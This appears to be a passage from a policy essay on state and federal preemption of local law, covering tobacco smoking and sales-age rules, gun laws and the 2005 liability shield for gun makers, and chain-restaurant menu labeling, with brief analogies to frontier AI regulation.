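Many states passed a weak statewide smoking law with many exemptions and barred local smoking rules in the same bill. A legislator could vote for such a bill as a health measure, and it did protect some people in towns that had no rule. But it also prevented every town from closing the exemptions.

Mowery and colleagues report that health groups took several years to agree on the dangers of preemption, and that more states passed preemptive laws in the meantime. Crosbie and Schmidt count division among health advocates as one of the harms of preemption. The disagreement is understandable, because a weak statewide law gives some protection immediately, while the stronger local laws it prevents might never have passed anyway.

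At the peak in the 1990s, more than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption, according to Mamudu and colleagues. In 1994, for example, Tennessee barred local rules on tobacco advertising, youth access and indoor smoking.

In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal its bar on local smoking restrictions. Eight more states had followed by 2011, one of them only for some settings. Courts in Kentucky and South Carolina ruled that state laws long assumed to preempt local smoke-free ordinances did not. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the number of states barring local smoking rules in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009.

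But repeal was slow. Crosbie and Schmidt found that states had fully repealed ten of 25 state laws that preempted local smoke-free rules, after an average of 11 years. That average leaves out the laws still in force, so the typical preemptive law lasts longer. Frontier models change so quickly that 11 years would be a very long time for a mistaken AI safety rule to remain.

### How many local laws preemption blocked

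Mowery and colleagues made the first national attempt to measure the effects of preemption. They compared states with and without it at the end of 2001, when many states barred local rules and no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law. They combined legal databases with a large Census Bureau survey on tobacco use, and adjusted the survey results for tobacco taxes, state spending on tobacco control, region, the strength of state smoking laws and respondents' personal characteristics.

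Eighteen states had preemption, which had been in force for a median of 10.5 years. They averaged 34.8 local smoking ordinances each, compared with 80.8 elsewhere. The difference was not statistically significant because the numbers varied widely within each group. Among the states without preemption, California had 706 ordinances and Massachusetts had 471. Without those two, the group's average would be about 48.

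The survey results follow. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if preemption had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Outcome | States with preemption | States without | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor workers in a fully smoke-free workplace | 69.1% | 72.4% | 0.06 |
| Current smokers who favor indoor bans | 35.6% | 44.1% | 0.02 |
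| Former smokers who favor them | 62.8% | 68.7% | 0.06 |
| People who never smoked who favor them | 72.6% | 77.8% | 0.12 |

The abstract overstates the certainty of these results. It links preemption to fewer local ordinances, less protection for workers and less support among smokers, without saying that only the finding about smokers was significant at the usual level. Even that finding has two possible explanations. Mowery and colleagues suggest that local debates and experience with smoke-free laws may persuade smokers. But legislators may be more willing to preempt local rules in states where smokers already dislike them. Mowery and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison at one point in time cannot separate the two explanations.

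The comparison of ordinance counts also depends on how California is classified. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) classifies California as preempting local workplace smoking rules from 1999 onward, whereas Mowery and colleagues place it among the states without preemption. Moving California to the preemption group would reverse the comparison, to about 70 ordinances per state with preemption and 61 without. The averages therefore cannot show how many laws preemption prevented.

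Chakraborty and colleagues used a better design, following the 18 states that had preempted local workplace smoking rules at any point from 1999 to 2021 and comparing years with and without preemption. In years with preemption, about 0.37 fewer counties per state passed a new workplace smoking law (P = 0.002), or roughly one fewer county every three years. The share of counties passing such laws was also lower, but not quite significantly (P = 0.064). Only seven of the 18 states started or ended preemption during the period, and the sample left out states that had never used it.

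Localities in some states passed more smoke-free workplace laws after preemption ended. In Illinois, 27 localities passed them after repeal, compared with two before. Oregon localities passed seven in 2000 and 2001, none while the state preempted local laws from 2002 to 2008, and two afterward. New Jersey was an exception, with three passed during preemption and one after. In some states, repeal came with a strong statewide law, which left less need for local ones.

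Some localities kept legislating under preemption, usually on subjects the state had left open, such as smoking in parks or near transit stops. California's 1994 workplace law had 16 loopholes, and local governments had closed an average of six by 2018, according to research cited by Chakraborty and colleagues. Cities with larger populations, higher incomes and a greater share of white residents were more active, so the extra protection did not reach everyone equally.

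How many local governments would have acted without preemption is also uncertain. When Mamudu and colleagues interviewed people working on tobacco control in Appalachian Tennessee, several raised preemption as an obstacle without being asked. But they also described tobacco growing as part of the region's culture, and some of those counties might never have passed a strict ordinance.

The evidence that preemption blocked local laws is still strong, mainly because of preemption's direct effects. Florida's earlier local smoking ordinances stayed on the books, but authorities stopped enforcing them. The evidence is less precise about how many new local laws preemption prevented.

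### A higher sales age with a ceiling attached

Preemption returned when states raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* (Dobbs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2023) reviewed every state's law as of October 2022 and found that 26 states expressly barred stricter local sales ages, up from 19 before 2015. Seven states added or widened such a bar while raising the age, and no state removed one. Texas went furthest, replacing a savings clause that protected local rules with preemption.

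Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, supported state bills that expanded preemption in this way. Unlike the smoking laws of the 1990s, these bills set a standard that was strong for the time, a minimum sales age of 21. A state that had allowed sales at 18 gained a real protection, but its towns lost the ability to adopt stricter rules.

Massachusetts shows both the downside of preemption and the ways around it. Before the state's deadline, 230 of its 351 municipalities had raised the sales age themselves. Brookline later used another method, becoming the first U.S. city to ban tobacco sales to anyone born after the year 2000, so that the rule depended on a birth date instead of an age.

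Colorado, by contrast, repealed its tobacco preemption law in 2019, allowing cities and counties to raise the purchase age and to tax and regulate tobacco. Voters then approved at least nine local tax increases by ballot initiative, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022).

National rules can nevertheless cover places that local experiments miss, which is an argument for a federal floor. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a study of state laws in place before December 2019, when Congress raised the sales age to 21 nationwide. Counties with higher poverty and larger Black populations were less likely to have a sales age of 21. The national minimum could narrow that gap, and section 916 leaves states free to exceed it.

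### What preemption did to people's health

The most direct evidence comes from Oregon, which let existing local smoking bans stand but stopped other communities from passing new ones. In *The impact of clean indoor air exemptions and preemption policies*, Stark, Rohde and colleagues (2007) tested the urine of 84 nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers before and after a shift. Thirty-two worked in communities that banned smoking in bars and restaurants, and 52 in communities that allowed it.

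The researchers tested workers for a lung carcinogen found only in tobacco. Those exposed to smoke were significantly more likely than protected workers to have a detectable amount (P = 0.005). The review *Recent Contributions of Air- and Biomarkers to the Control of Secondhand Smoke* reports that their odds were almost six times as high, and their average level after a shift about twice as high. Each additional hour of exposure raised the level by about 6 percent.

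The study convincingly shows that a smoking ban protected workers from a carcinogen. Applying it to preemption requires assuming that more of the exposed communities would have banned smoking if the state had let them. The study also had a small sample and measured exposure rather than disease.

Evidence on local sales ages has a similar gap. *Do Local Tobacco-21 Laws Reduce Smoking among 18 to 20 Year-Olds?* estimates that local laws setting the age at 21 made the young adults they covered 1.2 percentage points less likely to smoke. A state that blocked such a law probably lost that benefit, unless it raised the age statewide.

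Advocates have made much larger claims. According to a 2016 fact sheet from ChangeLab Solutions, full preemption of local smoke-free laws led to 138,510 fewer adults trying to quit in a year. That figure is far too precise, because states that preempted local rules also differed from other states in taxes, tobacco growing and public attitudes, all of which affect smoking. Smoking was also falling nationwide, from 42.4 percent of adults in 1965 to 13.7 percent in 2018. Preemption may well have slowed the decline in some states, but nobody has established by how much.

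### The ban on smoking aboard flights

Strong tobacco rules can begin nationally rather than locally, as the uniform ban on smoking on aircraft did. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of two hours or less in 1987, extended the ban to almost all domestic flights in 1989, and added flights to and from other countries in 2000.

This approach suited aircraft better than restaurants because a flight can cross several states in an afternoon, and a smoking rule that changed at each border would be impractical. States also had little room to experiment, because Congress had barred them in 1978 from regulating airline services. Congress instead tested the policy itself, first banning smoking on short flights and then extending the ban after passengers and airlines had some experience of it.

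A complete ban also leaves states nothing stricter to require, so airlines would have faced the same rule under a floor or a ceiling. The 1965 cigarette label, however, was weaker than the warning the FTC had already written, and the ceiling kept states from requiring a stronger one.

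## Firearms: bans on local rules and limits on lawsuits

Firearm preemption often came with no rule at all, while tobacco preemption usually came with at least a weak health rule. Since the early 1980s, most states have barred local gun laws, and in 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun companies over crimes others commit with their products.

### From Morton Grove to 45 states

In 1981 Morton Grove, a small suburb of Chicago, banned private possession of handguns. The District of Columbia had a nearly identical law, but it is a federal enclave. Morton Grove showed that an ordinary town could do the same. Its ban survived a Second Amendment challenge. In 1984 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the state's gun laws allowed stricter local ones, according to *Preemption of Local Laws in Illinois*, a guide from the gun-control law center Giffords.

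Gun-rights groups feared that other towns would follow. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon*, a law review article that argues for more local authority, describes how the National Rifle Association (NRA) pressed state legislatures throughout the 1980s to limit or forbid local gun rules. The NRA and its allies warned of a "hodgepodge" of confusing restrictions and a "snowball effect" leading to sweeping bans. By 1986 the NRA had made preemption a "top legislative priority", according to The Regulatory Review's *Arguments Against a “Statutory Second Amendment”* (2022).

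The NRA's campaign resembled the tobacco industry's. Yeoman (1997), in *The Real State Takeover*, reported that the NRA and the Tobacco Institute both went from statehouse to statehouse because local activists were winning restrictions on their products. He wrote that banks and insurers often had an easier time in state legislatures but less need to override towns. The NRA's campaign was defensive, but its motives differed somewhat from the tobacco industry's and went beyond protecting sales, because many of its millions of members oppose gun restrictions on principle.

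Seven states expressly limited local gun laws when Morton Grove acted, and more than 40 did so 25 years later. Pagán, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws*, counted 43 such states in 2009 and 45 in 2018. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon* also counts 45, all but Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York. The advocacy group Everytown counts 42 in its *Fact Sheet Preemption Laws* because it includes only broad laws. The laws vary widely. California bars local rules on a few subjects, such as gun registration, while Pennsylvania forbids localities to regulate lawful gun ownership "in any manner".

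In 2010 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that municipal handgun bans like Morton Grove's were unconstitutional, but the campaign for preemption intensified. In the 2011–2012 session, legislators in nine states introduced bills based on a template from the American Legislative Exchange Council, where state legislators and companies draft bills together. The campaign had begun in response to handgun bans, but by then its supporters clearly wanted to stop milder local rules too.

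### Bans with no state rule behind them

State legislatures have often barred local gun rules on subjects where the state has no requirements of its own, which is vacuum preemption. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon* describes this as frequent, and Pagán and colleagues say the same of public health preemption generally. Neither source gives the share of gun preemption laws that fit this description. Some rules always remain, because federal law requires licensed dealers to keep records and forbids sales to certain people.

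Kansas City, Missouri, had 182 killings in 2020, its highest number ever. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Colorado Allows Tougher Local Gun Laws, Other States May Follow* (2021), Mayor Quinton Lucas said that he wanted to keep guns from domestic abusers and minors and to track stolen ones, but that state law had preempted the city "at every turn". These measures are modest compared with a handgun ban.

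Preemption has not ended local gun lawmaking. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon* reports that local ordinances still make up a majority of the country's gun laws, and presents this as evidence of what local governments would do with more freedom.

### Fines and removal from office

When a town passes a preempted law, a court ordinarily strikes it down and the town pays its own legal costs. Under punitive preemption, the town or its officials face penalties as well. Oklahoma passed the first punitive preemption law for guns in 2003. Florida followed in 2011, Kentucky in 2012, Mississippi in 2014 and Arizona in 2016. Kentucky's law included criminal liability for local officials.

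Florida's statute reserves "the whole field of regulation of firearms" for the state and voids local gun rules. Officials who knowingly and willfully violate it risk fines and removal from office, and their local governments risk paying damages and the other side's legal fees.

In February 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, the Florida city of Coral Gables proposed the state's first citywide ban on military-style assault rifles. A month later, city leaders abandoned the plan because they considered the penalties "too severe to ignore" and feared millions of dollars in costs.

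These penalties matter most when the law is unclear. Under ordinary preemption, a town can pass a rule that might be lawful and let a court decide. Officials who could lose their jobs for guessing wrong will probably avoid passing such rules. Many of the statutes also let private groups sue, so enforcement does not depend on the state government. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2018), listed a "private enforcement mechanism" among the improvements it sought to existing preemption laws.

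Nobody can count the local rules that penalties deterred, because rules that officials never propose leave no record. *The Firearm Preemption Phenomenon* concedes that the harm cannot be quantified and relies on cases like Coral Gables. These cases show convincingly that penalties can stop a proposal, but not how often this happens.

### The argument for one rule, and Colorado's answer

NRA-ILA gives two main reasons to stop localities from making their own gun laws. The first is that some localities have violated a constitutional right, as the District of Columbia and Chicago did with handgun bans that the Supreme Court later overturned. The second is that when rules vary within a state, a law-abiding gun owner can break an unfamiliar ordinance by driving to the next town.

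The constitutional argument for preemption was strongest in the 1980s, when courts were upholding local handgun bans and preemption protected gun owners from them. Since 2010, gun owners have been able to challenge handgun bans in court instead, but the limits of the constitutional right are still in dispute. In July 2026, a federal appeals court struck down New Jersey's bans on commonly owned rifles and magazines, and the Supreme Court was due to consider the issue in its next term, according to Reason's *New Jersey's bans on commonly owned rifles and magazines are unconstitutional* (2026). A Supreme Court ruling against such bans would probably rule out the one Coral Gables wanted, but it would not justify a state stopping a city from tracking stolen guns.

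Colorado addressed the concern about travelers with narrower limits on local rules. In 2021, after a forty-year national trend toward preemption, it became the first state to repeal most of its preemption of local gun laws. Local governments may now regulate guns unless state law expressly prohibits it. They still cannot restrict carrying guns in private vehicles, and they can impose criminal penalties only on people who knew, or reasonably should have known, that they were breaking a local rule.

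Colorado's compromise suggests that the traveler argument justifies uniform rules on transporting guns, and perhaps on carrying them. The argument is weaker for rules on how gun shops store their stock, because shops stay in one place.

### What the 2005 Act bars

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun stores and four distributors, arguing that they had created a public nuisance (a legal term for harm to the community at large) that raised the city's costs for police, firefighters and its public hospital. New Orleans sued over gun design, arguing that manufacturers had failed to use technology that would let only the registered owner fire a weapon. Plaintiffs representing 30 states eventually brought such suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025).

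Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It generally bars civil suits, in federal or state court, against makers, importers, distributors and sellers of guns and ammunition when the harm comes from someone else's criminal or unlawful use of the product. Congress did not replace the barred state-law claims with a new federal duty of care, so for those claims the Act is close to vacuum preemption, though federal rules on gun sales remained in force. The Act is also the closest precedent for proposals to shield AI developers from liability when other people misuse their models.

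The Act allows several kinds of lawsuit to continue:

- suits against a person convicted of supplying a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it in certain serious crimes
- suits against a seller for negligent entrustment (giving a gun to someone likely to misuse it) or for negligence per se (negligence based on breaking a law)
- suits against a company that knowingly broke a federal or state law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate, or sufficiently direct, cause of the harm
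- suits for breach of contract or warranty
- suits over defects in design or manufacture
- enforcement actions by the U.S. attorney general under federal gun laws.

Earlier versions of the bill would also have let people sue over recklessness or gross negligence. Congress dropped that provision before passing the Act.

Supporters argued that a single successful suit could destroy the industry and that lawful businesses should not pay for strangers' crimes. They also argued that if manufacturers went bankrupt, citizens could not buy the guns they had a right to own. Senator Ted Cruz and 76 other members of Congress repeated this last argument to the Supreme Court in 2026, according to Schaerr Jaffe's *Brief Filed in National Shooting Sports Foundation v. James* (2026). Senator Dianne Feinstein, who opposed the bill, replied that companies are normally liable for their own negligence even when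 someone else is also at fault. She said the Act gave gun companies an immunity that no other industry had.

Opponents also argued that the financial threat was exaggerated, since only 57 of 10 million injury and damage suits filed between 1993 and 2003 involved the gun industry. But one suit by a large city can cost far more than an ordinary claim, and a company has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. Supporters could not prove that the threat was serious either, because most gun companies were privately owned and did not publish their legal costs. Some courts were already rejecting the cities' claims. The Illinois Supreme Court threw out Chicago's in 2004, a year before Congress acted.

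### How courts have read the exceptions

Most of the legal disputes concern the exception for companies that knowingly break a law on gun sales or marketing. Lawyers call it the predicate exception because the lawsuit depends on an underlying ("predicate") violation. Courts have disagreed about which laws are "applicable" to gun sales, a term the Act does not define.

In 2008 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, rejected a suit by New York City that relied on a general criminal nuisance law. The court said it would accept a statute as a basis for a suit if it expressly regulated guns, had already been applied by courts to gun sales, or clearly concerned gun sales. In 2009 another federal appeals court refused to accept California's general nuisance laws. An Indiana court had reached the opposite conclusion about Indiana's nuisance statute in 2007.

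Plaintiffs have done better when they could show that a company broke a specific gun law. In 2012 a New York court let a student who had been shot continue his suit over a dealer's sale of 87 handguns to a trafficker in one transaction. He and his father claimed that the companies involved had knowingly violated federal rules on sales records.

The best-known exception to this pattern came from the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Victims' families sued the companies that made and sold the rifle under Connecticut's general law against unfair trade practices, arguing that the companies had marketed it for illegal violence. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because Connecticut courts had already applied that law to gun sales. The families settled with Remington, the main defendant, for $73 million in 2022.

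The U.S. Supreme Court first interpreted the exception in detail in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued seven manufacturers and a distributor, claiming that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to impose controls that would have stopped those sales, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to drug cartels.

All nine justices rejected the suit. Mexico relied entirely on the theory that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales, which requires active participation in a crime. The Court found that Mexico had not identified any specific criminal sale that the manufacturers had assisted. Mexico itself stated in its complaint that the manufacturers treated dishonest dealers the same as honest ones. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails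 to make follow the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025). The Court added that the exception "would swallow most of the rule" if it covered such claims.

### State laws written to fit the exception

In 2021, New York passed a statute aimed specifically at the gun industry, so that a violation could serve as the basis for a lawsuit under the predicate exception. Companies that sell in New York must have "reasonable controls," such as screening buyers and preventing theft from stock, to keep people from selling, owning or using their products illegally. Ten states have passed such laws since 2021, according to the abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Mullenix on the States’ Public Nuisance Firearms Statutes* (2026).

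The industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, challenged New York's law before the state had enforced it. The Second Circuit ruled in July 2025 that the law fits the exception on its face, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026. The law firm commentary *The Supreme Court’s Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way*, from Boies Schiller Flexner, encourages other states to pass similar laws but acknowledges that the Court's refusal does not set a precedent. Because the association challenged the whole law before it was enforced, it had to show that the law had no valid use. A company that the state sues could have an easier time challenging it. New York's attorney general has already used the law against sellers of parts for untraceable "ghost guns", and survivors of a mass shooting in Buffalo have sued under it.

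The association told the Supreme Court that the appeals court's ruling "blows a gaping hole" in the Act, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Rebuffs Challenge to New York Law Allowing Suits Against Gun*. It argues that the exception covers only breaches of specific obligations. This argument is serious because a duty to use "reasonable" controls closely resembles the ordinary negligence claims that the Act was meant to stop, and a state could revive those claims just by writing them into a statute. But the states have the better textual argument, because Congress expressly preserved suits based on state laws about gun sales and did not require those laws to be specific.

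Turley (2026), in *Lock and [Re-]Loaded*, argues that federal law preempts New Jersey's version, relying partly on the Mexico decision. But that decision concerned companies accused of helping others break the law, and it did not decide what a state may require of a company's own sales practices. In September 2026 a federal appeals court revived the association's challenge to the New Jersey law without ruling on whether the law was valid, as Janoski (2026) reported in *Appeals court revives suit over NJ firearms law*. More than 20 years after Congress passed the Act, courts are still working out what one of its exceptions means.

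### What people lose when they cannot sue

First, limits on lawsuits can leave victims without compensation. A person who commits a shooting may be dead or have no money, so a company that contributed to the harm may be the only defendant able to pay. The Sandy Hook families received $73 million because they were able to sue under the exception. Victims with similar injuries in another state where courts had never applied a trade practices law to guns might recover nothing.

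The public also loses information when suits are barred. Before a trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. Many of the tobacco industry's internal papers became public through discovery. If a judge dismisses a suit at the outset, the plaintiff usually never sees the company's records. Mexico's suit failed partly because Mexico could not identify particular illegal sales, and manufacturers' records of their business with dealers might have helped it do so. The Act is not the only obstacle, since all plaintiffs have to make plausible claims before discovery. No one can know what the barred suits would have uncovered, but a government that bars them needs another source of information, such as mandatory reports or inspections.

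Fear of lawsuits can also influence what companies make and how carefully they sell it. The Congressional Research Service cites one study that found handgun production and sales rose after the Act, with little effect on rifles and shotguns. A single study of sales cannot show whether companies became less careful or more people were shot.

### What the studies of gun deaths show

Many studies link stricter state gun laws to fewer deaths, but few examine preemption itself. Cornell, Roberts and colleagues (2025) come closest in *State Gun Laws and Firearm-Related Homicides and Suicides, 2017-2022*. They used Giffords scores for ten categories of state gun law, including local authority to regulate guns. After they adjusted for race, age, sex, poverty and other local characteristics, states that gave localities more authority had fewer gun suicides, but there was essentially no relationship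 with gun homicides (P = 0.97).

This is weak evidence that preemption increases deaths. States that allow local gun laws also tend to have stricter laws of their own, and the categories overlapped so much that the researchers had to analyze each one separately. The result for local authority may reflect those other laws. The result also does not match the usual argument for local control, that cities need it to reduce shootings by criminals. If local rules were responsible, one would expect at least some effect on homicides.

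Pagán and colleagues found that states with more gun deaths were more likely to have preemption. This could be because preemption leads to deaths, or equally because states where many people own guns have both more gun deaths and more voters who oppose local restrictions.

The evidence on state borders is more useful for choosing between national designs. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* (Liu, Siegel and Sen, 2022) covers the 48 contiguous states from 2000 to 2019, a period with 662,883 gun deaths. Its model estimated how a state's gun death rate varied with its own laws and with laws in other states, giving more weight to nearby states. It adjusted for differences in population, poverty, crime and politics.

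Laws that require a permit to buy any firearm had the clearest results. The estimates compare all 48 states having such a law with none having one.

| Outcome | Link with a state's own permit law | Link with other states' permit laws |
|---|---|---|
| All gun deaths per 100,000 people | 1.79 fewer | 10.60 fewer |
| Gun homicides per 100,000 people | 1.26 fewer | 9.01 fewer |
| Gun suicides per 100,000 people | 0.52 fewer (not significant) | 1.10 fewer (not significant) |

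The direction of these results is plausible, because guns are easy to move and police in states with strict laws often trace crime guns to purchases in other states. But the estimated effect is implausibly large. The two homicide estimates add up to more than ten deaths per 100,000 people, while the median state had 3.61 gun homicides per 100,000. The model also extrapolates to nationwide conditions that have never existed, and its estimates for the other laws were mixed. Background checks at gun shows, for example, had no significant association with deaths either within a state or across borders.

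If guns from states with weak laws do reach neighboring states, no state can fully protect its residents on its own. This supports a national minimum, which would raise standards in the states where the guns originate. A federal ceiling with the same permit requirement would also raise those states' standards, but would prevent other states from going further. A weak ceiling could harm strict states by lowering both their own standards and their neighbors'. The argument for a national minimum also applies to frontier AI, because people anywhere in the country can use a model trained in a state with weak rules.

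Guns moving across borders also make state and local experiments harder to judge. In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues found that researchers underestimate the effect of a state's gun laws if they ignore weaker laws in neighboring states. A city could try a good policy, see little improvement because guns keep arriving from elsewhere, and wrongly conclude that the policy does not work.

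## Menu labeling: a national rule that came with a ceiling and arrived late

New York City began requiring calorie counts on restaurant menus in 2008, and a national requirement took effect ten years later. Congress adopted the city's idea almost unchanged, which it never did with local gun laws or the strongest cigarette warnings. It also barred states and cities from going further, and that ban took effect eight years before federal regulators began to enforce the national rule.

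### New York's two calorie rules

In December 2006, New York City's Board of Health ordered restaurants that already published calorie counts, such as on a website, to add them to menus and menu boards. More than half of the city's adults were overweight or obese, and officials believed that few customers saw the counts where restaurants posted them. The rule covered about 2,375 of the city's more than 23,000 food establishments, including chains such as McDonald's.

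Covering only restaurants that had volunteered calorie counts was a mistake, because a restaurant could escape the rule by withdrawing them, and many did. The rule also conflicted with the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, the federal law behind the "Nutrition Facts" panel on packaged food. That Act let states require nutrition labels in restaurants but barred them from regulating voluntary nutrition claims, such as "low sodium", except with rules identical to the federal ones.

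The New York State Restaurant Association sued, and in *New York State Restaurant Ass'n v. New York City Board of Health* (2007), a federal judge in the Southern District of New York ruled that the 1990 Act preempted the city's rule because the rule regulated voluntary claims. He added that the city could make calorie counts mandatory instead.

The city did so in January 2008, for every chain with 15 or more outlets nationwide. Calorie counts had to be as prominent as the item's name or price. Restaurants proposed posters, brochures and food wrappers instead, and when the city refused, the association sued again. It lost on appeal in *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), where the Second Circuit concluded that the city had entered an area that Congress "intentionally left open to state and local governments". The FDA filed a brief supporting the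 city. Federal law had blocked the first rule and allowed the second, although both required the same calorie counts on the same menu boards.

Other governments were already following. The judge in the 2007 case received copies of seventeen similar measures that states, counties and cities had passed or were considering. According to *Menu Labeling and Calories Purchased in Restaurants*, more than 40 states and municipalities proposed labels before the national rule and 11 put them into practice. Namba, Auchincloss and colleagues (2013), in *Exploratory Analysis of Fast-Food Chain Restaurant Menus*, count 18 rather than 11, perhaps because they include laws that never took full effect. The local rules also varied, with Philadelphia and King County, Washington, requiring menus to list some nutrients as well as calories.

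### Why restaurants came to support a national rule

By 2009 the industry had lost its main legal argument, and chains faced a growing number of inconsistent local rules. The National Restaurant Association then supported a single federal rule, which Congress passed in March 2010 as section 4205 of the Affordable Care Act.

A uniform rule was financially valuable to companies that sell the same food in every state, but the industry's change of position also fits defensive preemption. *Menu labeling, calories, and nutrient density* (Ho, Mbonu and colleagues, 2020) cites the economist George Loewenstein's argument that the food industry embraced calorie labels as "the lesser of evils", to ward off more effective measures. His argument is an outsider's interpretation, not an admission like the Philip Morris memos.

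The terms of the deal are better evidence. An earlier bill would have required menus to list calories, saturated fat, trans fat, carbohydrates and sodium, but Section 4205 requires only calories there. A national rule requiring all five would have been just as uniform, so the industry evidently cared about how much it had to disclose as well as consistency. Some of its reasons may have been practical, since five numbers beside each item would crowd a menu board.

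Health advocates gained labels in every state, including many where the legislature had shown no interest. In return, they gave up the chance to win stronger labels for large chains city by city. Legislators had made a similar trade in the 1990 Act. During the debate, Representative Edward Madigan described preempting burdensome state laws as the fairest way to win the food industry's support, according to the National Association of Convenience Stores' *Complaint* (2017).

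### What section 4205 requires and forbids

The national rule, printed in full in the Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Nutrition Labeling of Standard Menu Items at Chain Restaurants*, applies to chains with 20 or more locations that use the same name and sell substantially the same items, even if each location has a different owner. These chains must post the calories in each standard item on menus and menu boards, including at the drive-through, along with a short statement about daily calorie needs. They must also give written information on other nutrients to customers who ask. Daily specials and items on the menu for less than 60 days a year are exempt.

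States and cities may not impose any nutrition labeling requirement on these chains that is "not identical to" the federal one. The FDA judges a local rule by what it requires, not by its wording, so a state can copy the federal duty in its own words but cannot add a nutrient or choose another format. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2023), a state may ask the FDA for an exemption if its rule meets a particular need for information that federal law does not and would not unduly burden interstate commerce.

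Chains with fewer than 20 locations remain under state and local law unless they opt in to the federal rule by registering with the FDA every other year, so they can choose which government's labeling rule to follow.

Section 4205 also limits the FDA. The agency may add nutrients to the written information that customers can request, but Ho and colleagues cite a finding that only 0.1 percent of restaurant customers look at nutrition information before they buy. The section gives the FDA no similar power over menus, so requiring sodium on menus nationwide would probably take another act of Congress, as stronger warnings on cigarette packs did for decades.

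### How New York kept a sodium warning

Section 4205 does not affect state or local rules that require a warning about "the safety of the food or component of the food". In its final rule, *Food Labeling; Nutrition Labeling of Standard Menu Items in Restaurants* (2014), the FDA agreed that such warnings could concern hazards other than germs.

In September 2015, New York City's Board of Health ordered chains with 15 or more outlets to put a symbol of a saltshaker inside a black triangle on any item with more than 2,300 milligrams of sodium, the most that federal guidelines recommend for a whole day. The National Restaurant Association sued two days after the rule took effect, and preemption was among its arguments. Hodge and Barraza (2016), in *Legal Regulation of Sodium Consumption to Reduce Chronic Conditions*, thought the exemption most likely covered sodium warnings. A New York appeals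 court upheld the rule in 2017.

New York therefore cannot make a large chain print the amount of sodium in a sandwich, but it can make the chain warn customers when that amount is dangerously high. The warning covers far fewer items than a requirement to list sodium for every item would. Namba and colleagues found that the average fast-food entrée had about 1,100 milligrams of sodium, less than half the amount that triggers the warning. Still, one sentence in the statute preserved a useful local power by naming a kind of rule that states could keep. A frontier AI law could do the same for some state rules, such as those on public warnings about a dangerous model.

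### A bar on state rules with no federal rule in force

Under the 1990 Act, the ban on state nutrition labels that differed from federal ones began only when federal regulations took effect. Congress did not repeat that condition for restaurants in 2010. The FDA concluded in its *Guidance for Industry* (2010) that section 4205 had barred non-identical state and local rules from the day President Obama signed it.

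The agency also thought the duty to post calories had begun that day, but chose not to enforce it yet. Arnold & Porter, the law firm that had represented the restaurant association against New York, called the FDA's view of the duty "highly controversial" in *FDA Answers Questions on When and How to Comply* (2010). The firm reported that Massachusetts and Davidson County, Tennessee, had repealed their labeling laws, while Philadelphia still enforced its own. In January 2011 the FDA withdrew its draft guidance on how restaurants should carry out their new duties but left its guidance on preemption in place.

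Section 4205 gave the FDA one year to propose regulations and no deadline to finish them. The agency published its proposal in April 2011 and its final rule in December 2014, and three postponements followed.

| When | Decision | Date by which chains had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | The FDA issued the final rule | December 1, 2015 |
| July 2015 | The FDA gave businesses another year | December 1, 2016 |
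| December 2015 | Congress blocked spending on the rule until a year after new guidance, which came in May 2016 | May 5, 2017 |
| May 4, 2017 | The FDA decided to reconsider parts of the rule | May 7, 2018 |

Some of the industry's objections were reasonable. The rule covered convenience stores and supermarkets that sold prepared food, and they had less experience with calorie labels than fast-food chains did. Their trade groups asked how to count calories in fried chicken when the pieces vary in size, and how to tell a menu from an advertisement. These problems explain little of the delay for the burger chains, which had been posting calories in New York since 2008.

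The FDA had tried to avoid leaving some food without any labeling rule. In 2014 it considered reading section 4205 to bar states from requiring labels even in some places the federal rule did not cover, such as trains and planes. It rejected that reading because it would create a "regulatory gap" that Congress had shown no sign of wanting. By then, however, the wait for the federal rule had already left a gap of more than four years.

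*Will We Have a Hodgepodge of Menu Labeling Laws*, published by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in May 2017, suggested that a food business might find it easiest to register voluntarily with the FDA, because it would then escape state and local labeling laws and the FDA would not enforce its own rule for another year. In effect, a small chain could opt in to vacuum preemption. California had meanwhile rewritten its law to apply only from the federal compliance date, so each federal delay postponed California's labels too.

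New York's restaurant chains kept posting calories during the delay, and McDonald's began labeling voluntarily in 2012. The delay mattered most in places that had repealed or suspended their own laws, or had stopped working on them because a federal rule seemed close.

### New York tries to enforce the same rule early

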